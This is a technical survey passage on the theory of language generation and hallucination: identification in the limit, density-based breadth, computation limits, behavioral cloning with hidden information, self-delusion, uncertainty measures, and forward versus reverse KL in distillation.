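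Labels also remove the conflict in Gold's setting. If the teacher eventually shows every possible string, valid or invalid, with a correct label, the learner can use the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong language before the true one differs from the true one on some string, and that string's label rules out the wrong language. Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that such labels make breadth and consistency compatible for every countable collection, and see this as a theoretical argument for training language models on human feedback. The argument is only suggestive, because the theorem assumes a label for every string, while human feedback covers a tiny fraction of possible outputs.

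### Covering half of the language

Covering all valid strings, or all but finitely many, is a strict requirement. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, instead measured what share of the language a learner covers. They put the language's strings in a fixed order, count how many of the first N the learner ever generates in an endless run, and divide by N. The *lower density* is the lowest value that this share keeps coming close to as N grows. The learner that generated powers of ten has a lower density of zero.

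They found an algorithm that, for any countable collection, eventually stops making mistakes and reaches a lower density of at least 1/8. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised this to 1/2. No learner can guarantee more, even if it knows the language, because the teacher can always show the first string that neither of them has used, and so take about half of the strings before the learner gets to them. If the teacher shows only part of the language, with a lower density of α, the learner can still guarantee α/2.

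With the powers-of-ten list, a learner can gain breadth without making mistakes forever. Each time an example rules out its current small language, the learner outputs the smallest unseen positive integer, then returns to a small language. If the true language is one of the small ones, this happens only finitely many times, so the mistakes stop. If all the positive integers are valid, it happens infinitely often, and with the teacher who shows every number twice, the learner generates every number from 2 upwards.

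Lower density counts everything the learner generates over an endless run, so it doesn't measure how much the learner could generate if training stopped at a given moment. Kleinberg and Wei also studied the languages a learner uses as working guesses. For some collections, any learner whose guesses eventually lie inside the true language must keep returning to guesses that cover almost none of it, although it can also guess languages with a density of 1 infinitely often. If training stopped at one of the small guesses, the learner could generate very little of the true language.

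### Holes in the coverage

A set can also have a high overall density and still have large gaps. If we remove the numbers from 2^k to 2^k + k from the positive integers, for every k, only about 200 of the first million are missing. The remaining numbers have density 1, but the gaps grow without limit. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore used *lower Banach density*, which measures the smallest share covered in any long window. The remaining numbers here have a lower Banach density of zero.

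A language model might cover a language well on average but neglect a whole topic or style. To study this, Kleinberg and Wei represent strings as points in space, with similar strings close together, and require good coverage of every large region. They found countable collections of languages for which any learner that eventually stops making mistakes must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. In two or more dimensions, this can happen even if the learner knows the language, because some long, thin regions contain very few of the language's strings.

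In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), they worked out the best possible local coverage for strings arranged along a line. Their formula uses chains of candidate languages, each strictly inside the one before. A chain divides the true language into layers, where each layer contains the strings that one candidate has and the next lacks. The teacher can take the first string in each layer, so from a layer with d strings in a window, the learner can count on at most d/2, rounded down. For a window of 100 strings:

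| Layers in the window | Strings the learner can secure | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 20 layers of 5 | 40 | 40% |
| 100 layers of 1 | 0 | 0% |

The best guarantee for a language depends on which chains the teacher can force the learner to follow. It can take any value from 0 to 1/2, depending on the language and the collection it belongs to. In one dimension, a single learner can achieve the best guarantee for every language at once, but in two or more dimensions, a learner that achieves it for one language may have to do worse on another.

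### Allowing mistakes to continue

All these learners must eventually stop making mistakes, which real language models don't do. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let a learner make mistakes forever, as long as they make up no more than a given share of its outputs in the long run. This allowance is unnecessary for countable collections, because a learner can already cover half of the language with only finitely many mistakes. Their new results therefore concern *uncountable* collections, which are too large to fit in a numbered list.

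For every hallucination rate above zero, there is a collection of languages that a learner can handle at that rate but not at any lower one. For another collection, a teacher can prevent any given learner from ever producing a new valid string. There is also a collection for which a learner can eventually stop making mistakes but covers only a vanishing share of the language, and no amount of hallucination raises that share above zero.

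This last result holds even though a learner that is allowed mistakes could list every possible string, because a string counts only if the learner outputs it before the teacher shows it. If valid strings are rare among all possible strings, the learner spends most of its time on invalid ones, and the teacher shows nearly all the valid ones first.

### What the limits mean for trained models

The impossibility theorems about breadth concern which strings a generator can produce at all, not how often it produces them. A softmax gives every string some probability, so an ordinary language model always has breadth and is never consistent, however well it has learned. The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues is more informative when a developer truncates the model's predictions, which gives some strings zero probability. If a collection of languages isn't identifiable, no combination of training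 and truncation can end up with exactly the right set of strings for every language in it.

The theorem doesn't prevent off-support mass from becoming very small. Suppose a learner has seen n random examples. It assigns probability 1 − 1/n to those examples, in proportion to their frequency, and spreads the remaining 1/n over all possible strings. Its off-support mass is at most 1/n, whatever the true language is, and its distribution approaches the true one as n grows. But its new outputs may still be mostly invalid. For example, if the true language is {1, …, 10} and the learner has seen all ten numbers, every new output is invalid.

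Log loss also gives a model evidence that Gold's learner doesn't have. If 20 random examples all lie between 1 and 10, an even distribution over 1 to 10 gives them about a million times as much probability as an even distribution over 1 to 20, so training on likelihood would quickly reject the larger guess. This stops working when the extra strings have very little probability. If a rival distribution gives the numbers from 11 to 20 a total probability of only one in a million, even 1,000 examples hardly distinguish it from the distribution over 1 to 10. This helps explain Angluin's 1988 result that drawing examples at random doesn't make an unidentifiable collection of languages identifiable if the true distribution can be any distribution over the language. Kalavasis and colleagues build on this result. If strings count as impossible whenever their probability is below a threshold, such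 as one in a billion, a learner doesn't have to determine whether a probability is exactly zero.

The positive theorems are hard to apply to finite training too, and they don't predict the error rate of a model trained on a trillion tokens. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner may make any finite number of mistakes before it succeeds, and the exponential rates that Kalavasis and colleagues proved include constants that depend on the unknown distribution.

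The impossibility results also assume that a single learner must succeed on every language in a collection. A network that almost never makes an illegal move in Othello doesn't contradict them, because it may fail on other games that would have produced the same training data. To apply the results to a particular network, a researcher would need to know which languages its architecture and training allow it to learn.

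Gold's asymmetry carries over to finite models in a weaker form. Log loss barely penalizes a small probability on an invalid string, so more valid text does little to correct the mistake. However, a single label marking the string as invalid would reveal the error.

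## Predicting an author who knew more than the model

The learners in Gold's setting have unlimited computing power and lack only evidence. A trained network lacks evidence too, but its computing power is also limited, so it can be uncertain about something that the preceding text already determines. It also has to predict text by authors who knew things they never wrote down. In both cases the author had one continuation in mind, but the model has to spread its probability over several.

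### A product followed by its factors

Some texts list a number and then its prime factors, smaller first, as in "1147 = 31 × 37". The author can write such a line by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but the model has the harder task of factoring the product, because it gets the product before either factor.

Suppose the model has learned that both primes in these lines have two digits. The smaller one can't be more than the square root of 1147, about 33.9. It can't be 11, because the larger one would then be about 104. Size alone leaves 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 and 31. If the model spreads its probability evenly over these six, its loss is log 6, or 1.79 nats, and five sixths of its probability is on impossible answers.

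Trial division removes the wrong candidates one at a time, since only 31 divides 1147 without a remainder.

| Candidates ruled out | Candidates left | Loss (nats) | Off-support mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1.79 | 83% |
| 13 | 5 | 1.61 | 80% |
| 13, 17, 19 | 3 | 1.10 | 67% |
| 13, 17, 19, 23 | 2 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Here the model has all the data it needs but can't do enough computation, whereas it lacks the data to predict a birthday that never appeared in the training text. A perfect reasoner would give 31 a probability of 1, because the arithmetic has only one answer. The even spread is a reasonable hedge only for a predictor that can't do the divisions before it has to answer.

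The order of the product and factors on a line matters only to a predictor with limited computation. There are 210 pairs of different two-digit primes. If authors use them equally often, a perfect reasoner's total loss on a line is log 210, or 5.35 nats, whether the product or the factors come first. A model that can multiply but not factor has the same loss when the factors come first, but a higher loss when the product comes first.

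A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a limited amount of work before each token, however hard the token is to predict. An author can quickly multiply two large primes and write the product before the primes. To predict the primes, the model would have to factor the product, and if they are large enough, no existing computer could do that in time. Kalai and colleagues apply their bound on errors to a similar case, in which a question asks the model to decrypt a message. If the encryption is secure, no efficient model can distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones, so a calibrated model that answers will usually be wrong.

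### Counting with and without written steps

Written reasoning gives a model more computation, because each token it writes becomes input for the next. This is how DeepSeek-R1 found the one D in "DEEPSEEK" when DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, did not. However, these are two different models, and both face a further obstacle because they receive the word as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as letters.

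Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, removed both complications. They showed seven language models a sequence of letters, one per message, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard version had 40 letters, and the two counts differed by about four. Each model answered once directly and once after written reasoning, from the same conversation.

A model that hasn't counted can give each letter a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 0.69 nats. The average loss of the direct answers was close to this, and was higher in all but the two easiest conditions. Missing computation can't explain a loss above 0.69, since giving each letter 1/2 would have scored better. The models were making confident predictions from poor evidence. Letters near the end of the sequence influenced their direct answers far more than letters in the middle.

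Written reasoning lowered the loss at every length and gave all positions nearly equal influence. In the examples Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back through the letters, wrote down intermediate counts, and based the final answer partly on those counts. This suggests that the models counted as they reasoned, rather than retrieving a count the network had already made, though the evidence comes from a small selection of traces. The models also wrote much more when there were more letters, as they would if they had to count again each time.

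Practice did not make up for the lack of written reasoning steps. When the models played ten games in a row without reasoning, and were told after each decision whether it was correct, their loss rose while their predictions became more confident.

A model that writes out its steps can still give the wrong final answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that listed the letters of "strawberry" with a running count. On long traces its final answer drifted to 6 or 8, although the written count was right throughout and the researchers could recover the correct value from the network's activations. The model failed to retrieve a count it already had, and more computation of the same kind might not fix that. A correct answer doesn't prove that a model counted, either. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 leading models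 answered the plain "strawberry" question correctly but could still get it wrong after small changes, such as an extra R. Its appendix presents evidence that developers had trained models on the plain question.

### Guessing a hidden fact and acting on it

*Behavioral cloning* means training a model to predict what a person will do, then letting it act on its predictions. This causes problems when the person had information the model lacks.

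Suppose a company records its employees opening office doors with keypads. Each office has its own four-digit code, and every employee types the right one the first time. A model trained on these recordings then has to open a door in a new office. It has learned how people use keypads but can't know this code, so its best prediction gives each of the 10,000 codes a probability of 1/10,000. If h is the hidden code and x is what the employee does, the prediction is

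P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h)

We can draw an action x directly from P(x), or we can draw a code h from P(h) and then draw x from P(x | h), which describes an employee who knows that the code is h. Any given action has the same probability under both methods, so sampling from the prediction is equivalent to making up a code and then behaving like someone who knows it.

So the model types a code, such as 4831, which will be wrong 9,999 times in 10,000. No employee in the recordings typed a wrong code, and a person who didn't know the code would have asked a colleague. The model doesn't generate such a request because the employees never needed to make one. If 1% of them had forgotten their code and asked, the model would generate a request 1% of the time, although it needs the code every time. Generating requests more often would raise its loss, just as abstaining too often did with birthdays.

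The author's hidden advantage can also be skill at computation. A clerk who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so a model that copies the clerk will rarely use one either, even if it is bad at arithmetic. A model that is better at arithmetic than the clerk it copies will use the calculator more often than it needs to.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) measures the harm in a small example. Gold is behind one door and a tiger is behind another. The expert knows which is which and opens the right door at once. A newcomer could first listen for a clue to where the tiger is, but the expert never listens, so a naive imitator doesn't either. It opens a door at random, for an average return of −45 before discounting. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) shows that, in general, a student who imitates a teacher with private information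 learns the teacher's average behavior over everything that information might have been. The paper's remedy is to mix imitation with reinforcement learning and adjust the balance during training.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, tested something similar on a 7-billion-parameter language model. They had the model solve mathematics problems, sometimes with the full solution in its prompt. On 100 fairly hard problems, including the solution raised the model's score from 30% to 98%. It also cut the average response from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and reduced the number of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" from 183 to 9. The researchers then made two training sets of 800 correct responses each, one written with the solutions in the prompt and one without, and trained a copy of the model on each.

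| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 54.8% | 37.9% | 92.2% |
| Trained on responses written without solutions | 51.0% | 40.0% | 90.9% |
| Trained on responses written with solutions | 20.2% | 12.7% | 65.5% |

Every response in both sets was correct, so bad answers can't explain the collapse. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the loss of expressions of doubt, which help a model detect that it has taken a wrong path. But the responses written with solutions in view were also about a sixth as long as the others, so a student that copies them does much less written computation. This comparison alone can't show how much of the damage came from each cause.

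### In what sense an imitator is calibrated

Imitation gives a model an incentive to make calibrated predictions about the author, because log loss rewards this kind of calibration. The keypad model's predictions are calibrated in this sense across many offices, as the prediction for the digit machine was.

The conclusion is right about the confidence that an output expresses. Suppose the employees always say "I'm sure the code is" before they give it. The model will give these words a probability near 1, then spread its probability evenly over the codes. Both predictions match how often employees say each thing, but the resulting sentence expresses certainty and is true one time in 10,000. Log loss compares the model's probabilities with what people wrote, not a sentence's confidence with the model's chance of being right. A user who sees only the sentence can't tell that the model is guessing,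 though a developer can see it from the probabilities.

Reinforcement learning can close this gap, because a reward for opening the door makes asking worthwhile. It won't if the reward favors guessing, as ordinary accuracy scores do.

We also can't infer from calibration on recorded behavior what happens after the model acts. The recorded histories contain only real employees' choices, but once the model types a code, the history it predicts from includes its own guess.

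### When a model treats its own output as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this affects later predictions. In its simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

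Now suppose the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with probability 1/2. If it then treats this choice like one of the expert's, it will predict with certainty that box 1 contains the prize, and it will be wrong half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

The remedy is to update differently on the model's own actions. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. After watching an expert, the right update is

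P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is there because the expert's choice depends on θ. The model's own choice doesn't, since the model couldn't see θ, so the factor has to go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

In the theory of causation, do(a) marks an action that someone imposed from outside, rather than one that arose from its usual causes. The model can still learn from the result of its action, but not from the fact that it acted.

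A second example shows how strong the effect can be. A gambling machine has five arms. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. Consider the odds that the arm just pulled is the best one, compared with any particular other arm:

| Result of the pull | Factor if the expert pulled | Factor if the model pulled |
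|---|---|---|
| Payout | 6 × 3 = 18 | 3 |
| No payout | 6 × 1/3 = 2 | 1/3 |

A model that uses the expert's column for its own pulls doubles the odds on an arm every time the arm fails. In one of the researchers' simulations, such a model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although arm 3 paid out only five times and arm 1 was the best. Two of the three models that made this mistake settled on wrong arms, while all three that used the correct update were mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Three runs of each kind is a small sample, but the result is unsurprising given the factors in the table.

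A model that makes this mistake at the keypad types 4831 and then predicts that the door will open. If it is writing a story or a report, it may add that the door opened, using one impossible output as the premise for others.

With the correct update, the model still picks a box at random, so its first guess can be wrong. But the update keeps the model from treating that guess as information, so the model can recover when it finds a frog.

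A network that has learned only to predict sequences has no separate factors that a developer could delete. Ortega and colleagues therefore proposed a change in training called *counterfactual teaching*. The model acts, and then an expert who can see the hidden fact reveals what they would have done. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, but the interaction continues from the model's own action. Over many interactions, the model learns that its past actions carry no information about the hidden fact.

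This needs an expert who is present during training, because a recording can't continue once the model does something different from the person in it. Switching to another recording that contains the model's action doesn't help, since the hidden fact may be different there. More recordings don't solve this, and the researchers left the problem open. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) makes progress under extra assumptions. It separates hidden information that the expert could see from disturbances that the expert couldn't see either, and infers what the expert could see from the history of an interaction.

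It is unclear how much self-delusion matters in deployed language models. Ortega and colleagues illustrate it with an imagined conversation in which an ordering system keeps insisting that the order is cheeseburgers after the customer has said it's tacos. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text reveals the hidden fact. Training a model on its own actions and their results, as in reinforcement learning, should also reduce it.

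### Spreading probability on purpose

Giving probability to things the author would never do, which has so far looked like a drawback, can be useful if a later stage of training picks out the good actions. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues argued this in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025), where the later stage is reinforcement learning.

The researchers start with a clone that copies the observed frequency of each action in each situation. Like an n-gram model without smoothing, it gives zero probability to any action it hasn't seen in that situation. Reinforcement learning that works by trying out the clone's actions can then never discover the missing ones. They proved that on some tasks, when there are too few demonstrations, at least half of all such clones lack an action they need to come close to the demonstrator's performance.

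Their alternative is the posterior predictive distribution for the demonstrator's behavior. With a uniform prior, this is add-one smoothing over the A possible actions in each situation.

Add-one smoothing did badly on words, and using it alone would ruin a robot's performance too, so they mix a little of it into the ordinary clone. For a task with 10 steps, 10 possible actions and 1,000 demonstrations, their formula gives the smoothed version a weight of 1/10. If a situation came up four times, and the demonstrator took one action three times and another once, the ordinary clone gives these actions 75% and 25%. The mixture gives them 70.4% and 23.9%, and gives each of the eight others 0.7%. In a situation that came up in all 1,000 demonstrations, an action that the demonstrator never took gets only 0.01%. The extra probability therefore goes mainly to situations where the model has little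 data on what the demonstrator would do.

Their main theorem has two parts. Let H be the number of steps in a task, S the number of situations and T the number of demonstrations. The mixture's expected shortfall compared with the demonstrator is at most a constant times

H² S log T / T

which is the same guarantee as for the ordinary clone. And, with high probability, the mixture gives every action that the demonstrator takes at least about 1/(A + H) of the demonstrator's own probability. This leaves out logarithmic factors, and the guarantee is weaker for actions that the demonstrator takes more often than about once in A times. A second theorem shows that no method with the same performance can guarantee much more than 1/A.

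Adding the same amount of random noise everywhere is much less effective. The noise has to shrink as demonstrations accumulate so that it doesn't disrupt situations where the right action is already clear, and this also reduces the guaranteed coverage.

Robot movements vary continuously, so counting doesn't work for them. The researchers instead trained a group of models on resampled versions of the demonstrations and measured how much the models' predictions differed in each situation. They then trained a diffusion model on the demonstrated movements, adding noise in proportion to that difference.

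To test whether this helped later learning, they let each robot practice and used the results to train a second network to rate movements. The robot then sampled several movements at each step and performed the one with the highest rating. The table shows success rates before and after practice.

| Task | Ordinary clone | Posterior clone |
|---|---|---|
| 16 simulated household tasks | 22% → 36% | 24% → 63% |
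| Real arm: pick up a banana | 2/20 → 10/20 | 4/20 → 16/20 |
| Real arm: put corn in a pot | 3/20 → 5/20 | 7/20 → 13/20 |

The arm had learned from only ten demonstrations, all with the corn. Each figure comes from twenty trials, so chance could have affected it a lot, especially with the banana, but the simulated results come from many more. Uniform noise also helped in simulation, though less, reaching 48% after practice.

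To find where the benefit came from, Wagenmaker and colleagues varied which clone they used for practice and which for the final test in one simulated task. The posterior clone succeeded in about 82% of final tests, whichever clone had practiced. The ordinary clone succeeded in 68% when it had practiced itself and 29% when the posterior clone had practiced instead. So the wider spread helped by providing better movements to choose from, not by producing better practice data.

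The theorem assumes that the demonstrator's actions depend only on what the model can also see, so it doesn't cover demonstrators who know a secret code. But the idea may partly solve the keypad problem. If asking a colleague is one of the possible actions, a posterior clone will occasionally ask, even though no employee ever did, and it can then learn through reinforcement learning that asking works. The researchers leave language models to future work.

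### Can a model tell ignorance from variety?

If a model could recognize its own ignorance, it could ask for help or compute for longer exactly when it needed to. But its prediction alone doesn't show whether it is ignorant. An even spread over six possible prime factors looks the same as a correct prediction for a six-sided die, just as the repeating machine and the ten-sided die looked the same before their first outputs.

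Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Illusion of Certainty*. For any prediction over K answers, one true distribution makes the forward KL divergence zero, and another makes it at least log K. The first is the prediction itself. The second puts all its probability on the answer to which the model gave the least. The model gave that answer a probability of at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least log K. Any formula that uses only the prediction gives the same value in both cases.

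The problem disappears if every question has only one right answer, because all uncertainty is then epistemic and a broad prediction always means ignorance. Most tests of uncertainty measures use such questions, which may explain why the measures seemed to work. Tomov and colleagues therefore added two sets of questions with several right answers, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They estimated the true distribution from how often Wikipedia mentions each answer, which for this question gave fuel 36%, heat 35% and oxygen 29%. For six language models, they scored how well several measures ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

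| Measure | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several right answers (MAQA) | Several right answers (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety in meaning among sampled answers | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear classifier on internal activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The measures dropped to near chance on MAQA and did only slightly better on AmbigQA. Part of the drop may come from how the test defines ignorance. A model that can name all three components of the fire triangle but nearly always answers oxygen has a high forward KL on this test, though most people would say it knows the answer. The researchers got similar distributions from other collections of text, so the choice of Wikipedia probably matters little.

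The poor scores for internal activations seem to contradict the high scores Ahdritz and colleagues got in 2024 when they used activations to predict a larger model's confidence. A classifier they trained only on Wikipedia even scored 0.82 on computer code and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer sites.

But they made the task easier by leaving out intermediate cases, in which the larger model was neither almost certain nor about as uncertain as the small one. When they put these back, accuracy for one pair of models fell from the high 80s to about 75%. They also treated the larger model's predictions as the truth. If neither model can factor a number, this method labels the uncertainty as real variety, although only one answer is possible. Their results show that a small model's activations contain information about how certain a larger model would be, but not that they contain information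 about which answers are possible.

The theorem doesn't rule out better detectors, because activations contain more information than the final prediction. One approach is to detect ambiguity separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that standard uncertainty measures, even when combined, didn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but that adding a classifier for ambiguous questions improved predictions of when a model would be wrong. Such a classifier only needs to recognize that a question has several right answers, which a model can often tell from the wording without knowing any of them.

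## Reversing the objective when one model copies another

If models give probability to impossible outputs because forward KL barely penalizes it, training them on reverse KL should reduce that probability but also make them leave out more real outputs. Researchers can test this with *distillation*, in which one model (the student) learns to copy another, usually larger model (the teacher), because they can compute the teacher's probability for any sentence the student writes, whereas nobody knows a sentence's true probability.

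### Why reverse KL fails on raw data

A developer who has only real examples can't use reverse KL by treating the training sample as the true distribution. Li and Malik (2018) explain in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that reverse KL is then infinite if the model gives any probability to an output outside the sample, so the model can only repeat training examples.

Suppose again that a process produces 100 outputs equally often, and that the training set contains 60 of them, once each.

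| Model | Forward KL to the sample (nats) | Reverse KL to the sample (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Produces all 100 real outputs equally often | 0.51 | infinite |
| Produces the 60 training examples equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Always produces the same training example | infinite | 4.09 |

A model that repeats one training example forever scores better under reverse KL than a perfect model does. Forward KL also favors copying the training sample exactly, but it gives the perfect model a small finite loss, so a network that generalizes can still do well. Li and Malik add that good-looking outputs are weak evidence of learning when the objective lets a model drop hard examples.

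### Distillation step by step

From here on, p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. In distillation on fixed text, the program takes a prompt and a response, which may come from a dataset or from the teacher. Both models read the response and compute a probability for every token v in the vocabulary at each position t. The usual loss is the forward KL at each position, summed over the response:

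Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log [p_t(v) / q_t(v)]

The program then adjusts the student to lower this loss. If the developer has the teacher's text but not its probabilities, the loss is ordinary log loss on that text.

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the response. The teacher reads it and computes its own probabilities at each position, and the loss is usually the reverse KL:

Σ_t Σ_v q_t(v) log [q_t(v) / p_t(v)]

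The program adjusts the student's predictions but treats the text they were made on as fixed. Summing over the whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of computation, so developers often compare the two models only on the token that the student wrote. Training then raises that token's probability if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and lowers it otherwise. This single-token estimate is right on average, but *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) warns that its noise can reduce diversity.

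Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 10%, the teacher gives it one in a million, and the two models agree on the relative probabilities of all other tokens. Forward KL is then 0.105 nats and reverse KL is 1.06 nats. If the teacher gives the token 10% and the student gives it one in a million, the two values swap.

The source of the training text matters too. Ordinary training never includes an impossible output. When the student generates the text, its mistakes appear in training, and the teacher gives them low probability, which trains the student to do the same.

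### The first tests

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, argued that a small student can't represent all the ways a large teacher might respond, so forward KL would make it spread probability over text the teacher would hardly ever write. They used reverse KL to train students to follow instructions, with training text written mainly by the students themselves. GPT-4 graded the answers to 500 test prompts on a scale where 100 means as good as the reference answers.

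| Student | Forward KL, fixed text | Log loss, teacher's text | Reverse KL, mainly student's text | Teacher (13 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 52.7 | 51.0 | 60.7 | 70.3 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | 68.6 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 73.7 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 |

Among the OPT students, the smallest gained most, as expected from the argument about limited capacity. Diversity seemed to fall only slightly. For a LLaMA student, the share of distinct four-word sequences was 99.0%, compared with 99.5% for one trained without a teacher, and the loss on real responses was 3.95, compared with 3.89. But neither measure would reveal a student that gives almost the same answer every time it sees the same prompt. Gu and colleagues didn't test for this, arguing that one correct answer is enough for many uses.

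They also changed the text and the divergence together, so we can't tell from their results which change helped. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately. Their teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and their students had between 77 million and 800 million. Training on the students' own text improved them 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. The researchers used forward KL for summarization and arithmetic, and a divergence close to it for translation, so most of the gain in these tests didn't require reversing the divergence.

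As the researchers moved in steps from forward to reverse KL, the student's summaries of an article became more alike. Their quality often improved, especially when the researchers sampled from the student's unaltered distribution. Lowering the *temperature*, which shifts sampling towards the most probable tokens, reduced these differences in quality. So a developer can get some of the benefit of reverse KL by sampling at a lower temperature from a student trained with forward KL.

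### What each direction does to entropy

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, repeated the separation with newer models. They trained a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics problems with each of three larger Qwen3 teachers, and tracked the average entropy of the student's next-token predictions. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it with every teacher, whether the teacher or the student generated the text. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but the choice of divergence had an effect two to three times as large. They ran each setting only once.

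For forward KL, they also proved an exact formula. Let z_v be the score that the student gives token v before the softmax, and imagine multiplying all its scores by a number slightly above or below 1. At a minimum of the loss, this small change makes no difference to first order, which requires

average of Σ_v p(v) z_v = average of Σ_v q(v) z_v

where the averages run over all contexts in the training data. Since log q(v) is z_v minus a constant for each context, −Σ p log q and −Σ q log q must also have the same average. The first of these is the training loss, and the second is the student's entropy. The loss also equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL, so

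average entropy of q = average entropy of p + average KL(p‖q)

A student that can't match its teacher therefore has higher entropy than the teacher, by exactly the remaining divergence. The first prediction for the digit machine is an extreme case, because all of that prediction's entropy is divergence.

Ordinary training on text is a special case in which the data-generating process is the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman found that the entropy of OLMo 2 and Pythia models closely matched their loss, as the formula predicts. They conclude that pretrained models tend to give probability to outputs that the data-generating process would never produce, rather than being overconfident.

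The formula supports only part of this conclusion. For example, one word might come next 90% of the time and another 10%. A model that gives each word 50% has too much entropy, and the formula holds exactly, but the model gives no probability to impossible words. Extra entropy shows that a model spreads its probability too widely on average, but not how much of it goes to impossible outputs.

### A flexible student and the two-cluster picture

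The case for reversing the divergence often rests on the example of a bell curve fitted to two clusters, but a bell curve is too simple to match that data. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fitted a target with two peaks using a model that could set the probability of every value separately. Both directions of the divergence recovered both peaks. A large language model is more like this flexible model than like a bell curve.

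The two divergences also become nearly equal when the student is close to the teacher. Both are then approximately

½ Σ_v [q(v) − p(v)]² / p(v)

If the teacher gives two tokens 50% each and the student gives them 51% and 49%, forward and reverse KL are both 0.0002 nats. The direction matters only if the student is far from the teacher, either because it lacks capacity or because training hasn't brought it close yet.

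The Qwen3 student was evidently far enough away, since its entropy clearly depended on the direction. In *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, Luong, Tran and Chen (2026) identify one way reverse KL reduces diversity. Part of its gradient keeps raising the target token's score even when the student already matches the teacher. Removing that part gave them a better balance of quality and diversity.

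Reverse KL doesn't always narrow predictions. It equals −Σ q log p minus the student's entropy. If the teacher's distribution is nearly flat, the first term barely depends on what the student predicts, and subtracting the entropy favors a broad prediction. In a small artificial model, Zucchet and Linderman found that reverse KL raised the student's entropy above the teacher's when the student had to learn too many contexts or the teacher was too uncertain. They saw no such increase on average in language models.

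The narrowing can also compound. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment with worked solutions. The extra information makes the teacher more certain, the student copies that certainty, and the next teacher is a copy of the narrower student. When Zucchet and Linderman trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model this way on chemistry questions, reverse KL made its entropy collapse. A mixture of the two divergences prevented the collapse when the teacher changed slowly. As long as entropy didn't collapse, performance varied by only a few percentage points across settings.

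Developers can use different directions for different tokens. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports consistent gains on six mathematics benchmarks from adding forward KL only where the teacher is uncertain.

### When the expert makes mistakes

If the expert is perfect and the student is able to match it, then in theory no method can beat learning from recordings of the expert in the worst case, and longer tasks need not require more recordings. Yet on-policy distillation often does better in practice. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by supposing that the expert is noisy. At each step, the expert acts correctly with probability 1 − η and follows some source of errors with probability η. The student's goal is to perform as well as the expert would without the errors.

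They proved that the number of recordings needed can grow as fast as 1/(1 − η)^H, where H is the number of steps. With η = 0.2, only about one recording in 1,000 gets through 31 steps without an error, and only one in 5 billion gets through 100. The expert's actions after an error may be of little use for learning how to continue from a correct position.

In on-policy training, the student chooses the steps and the expert only supplies the action it would take at each one. A bad suggestion doesn't change the student's position, so the next suggestion can still be useful. The number of rounds needed then grows at most with the square of H.

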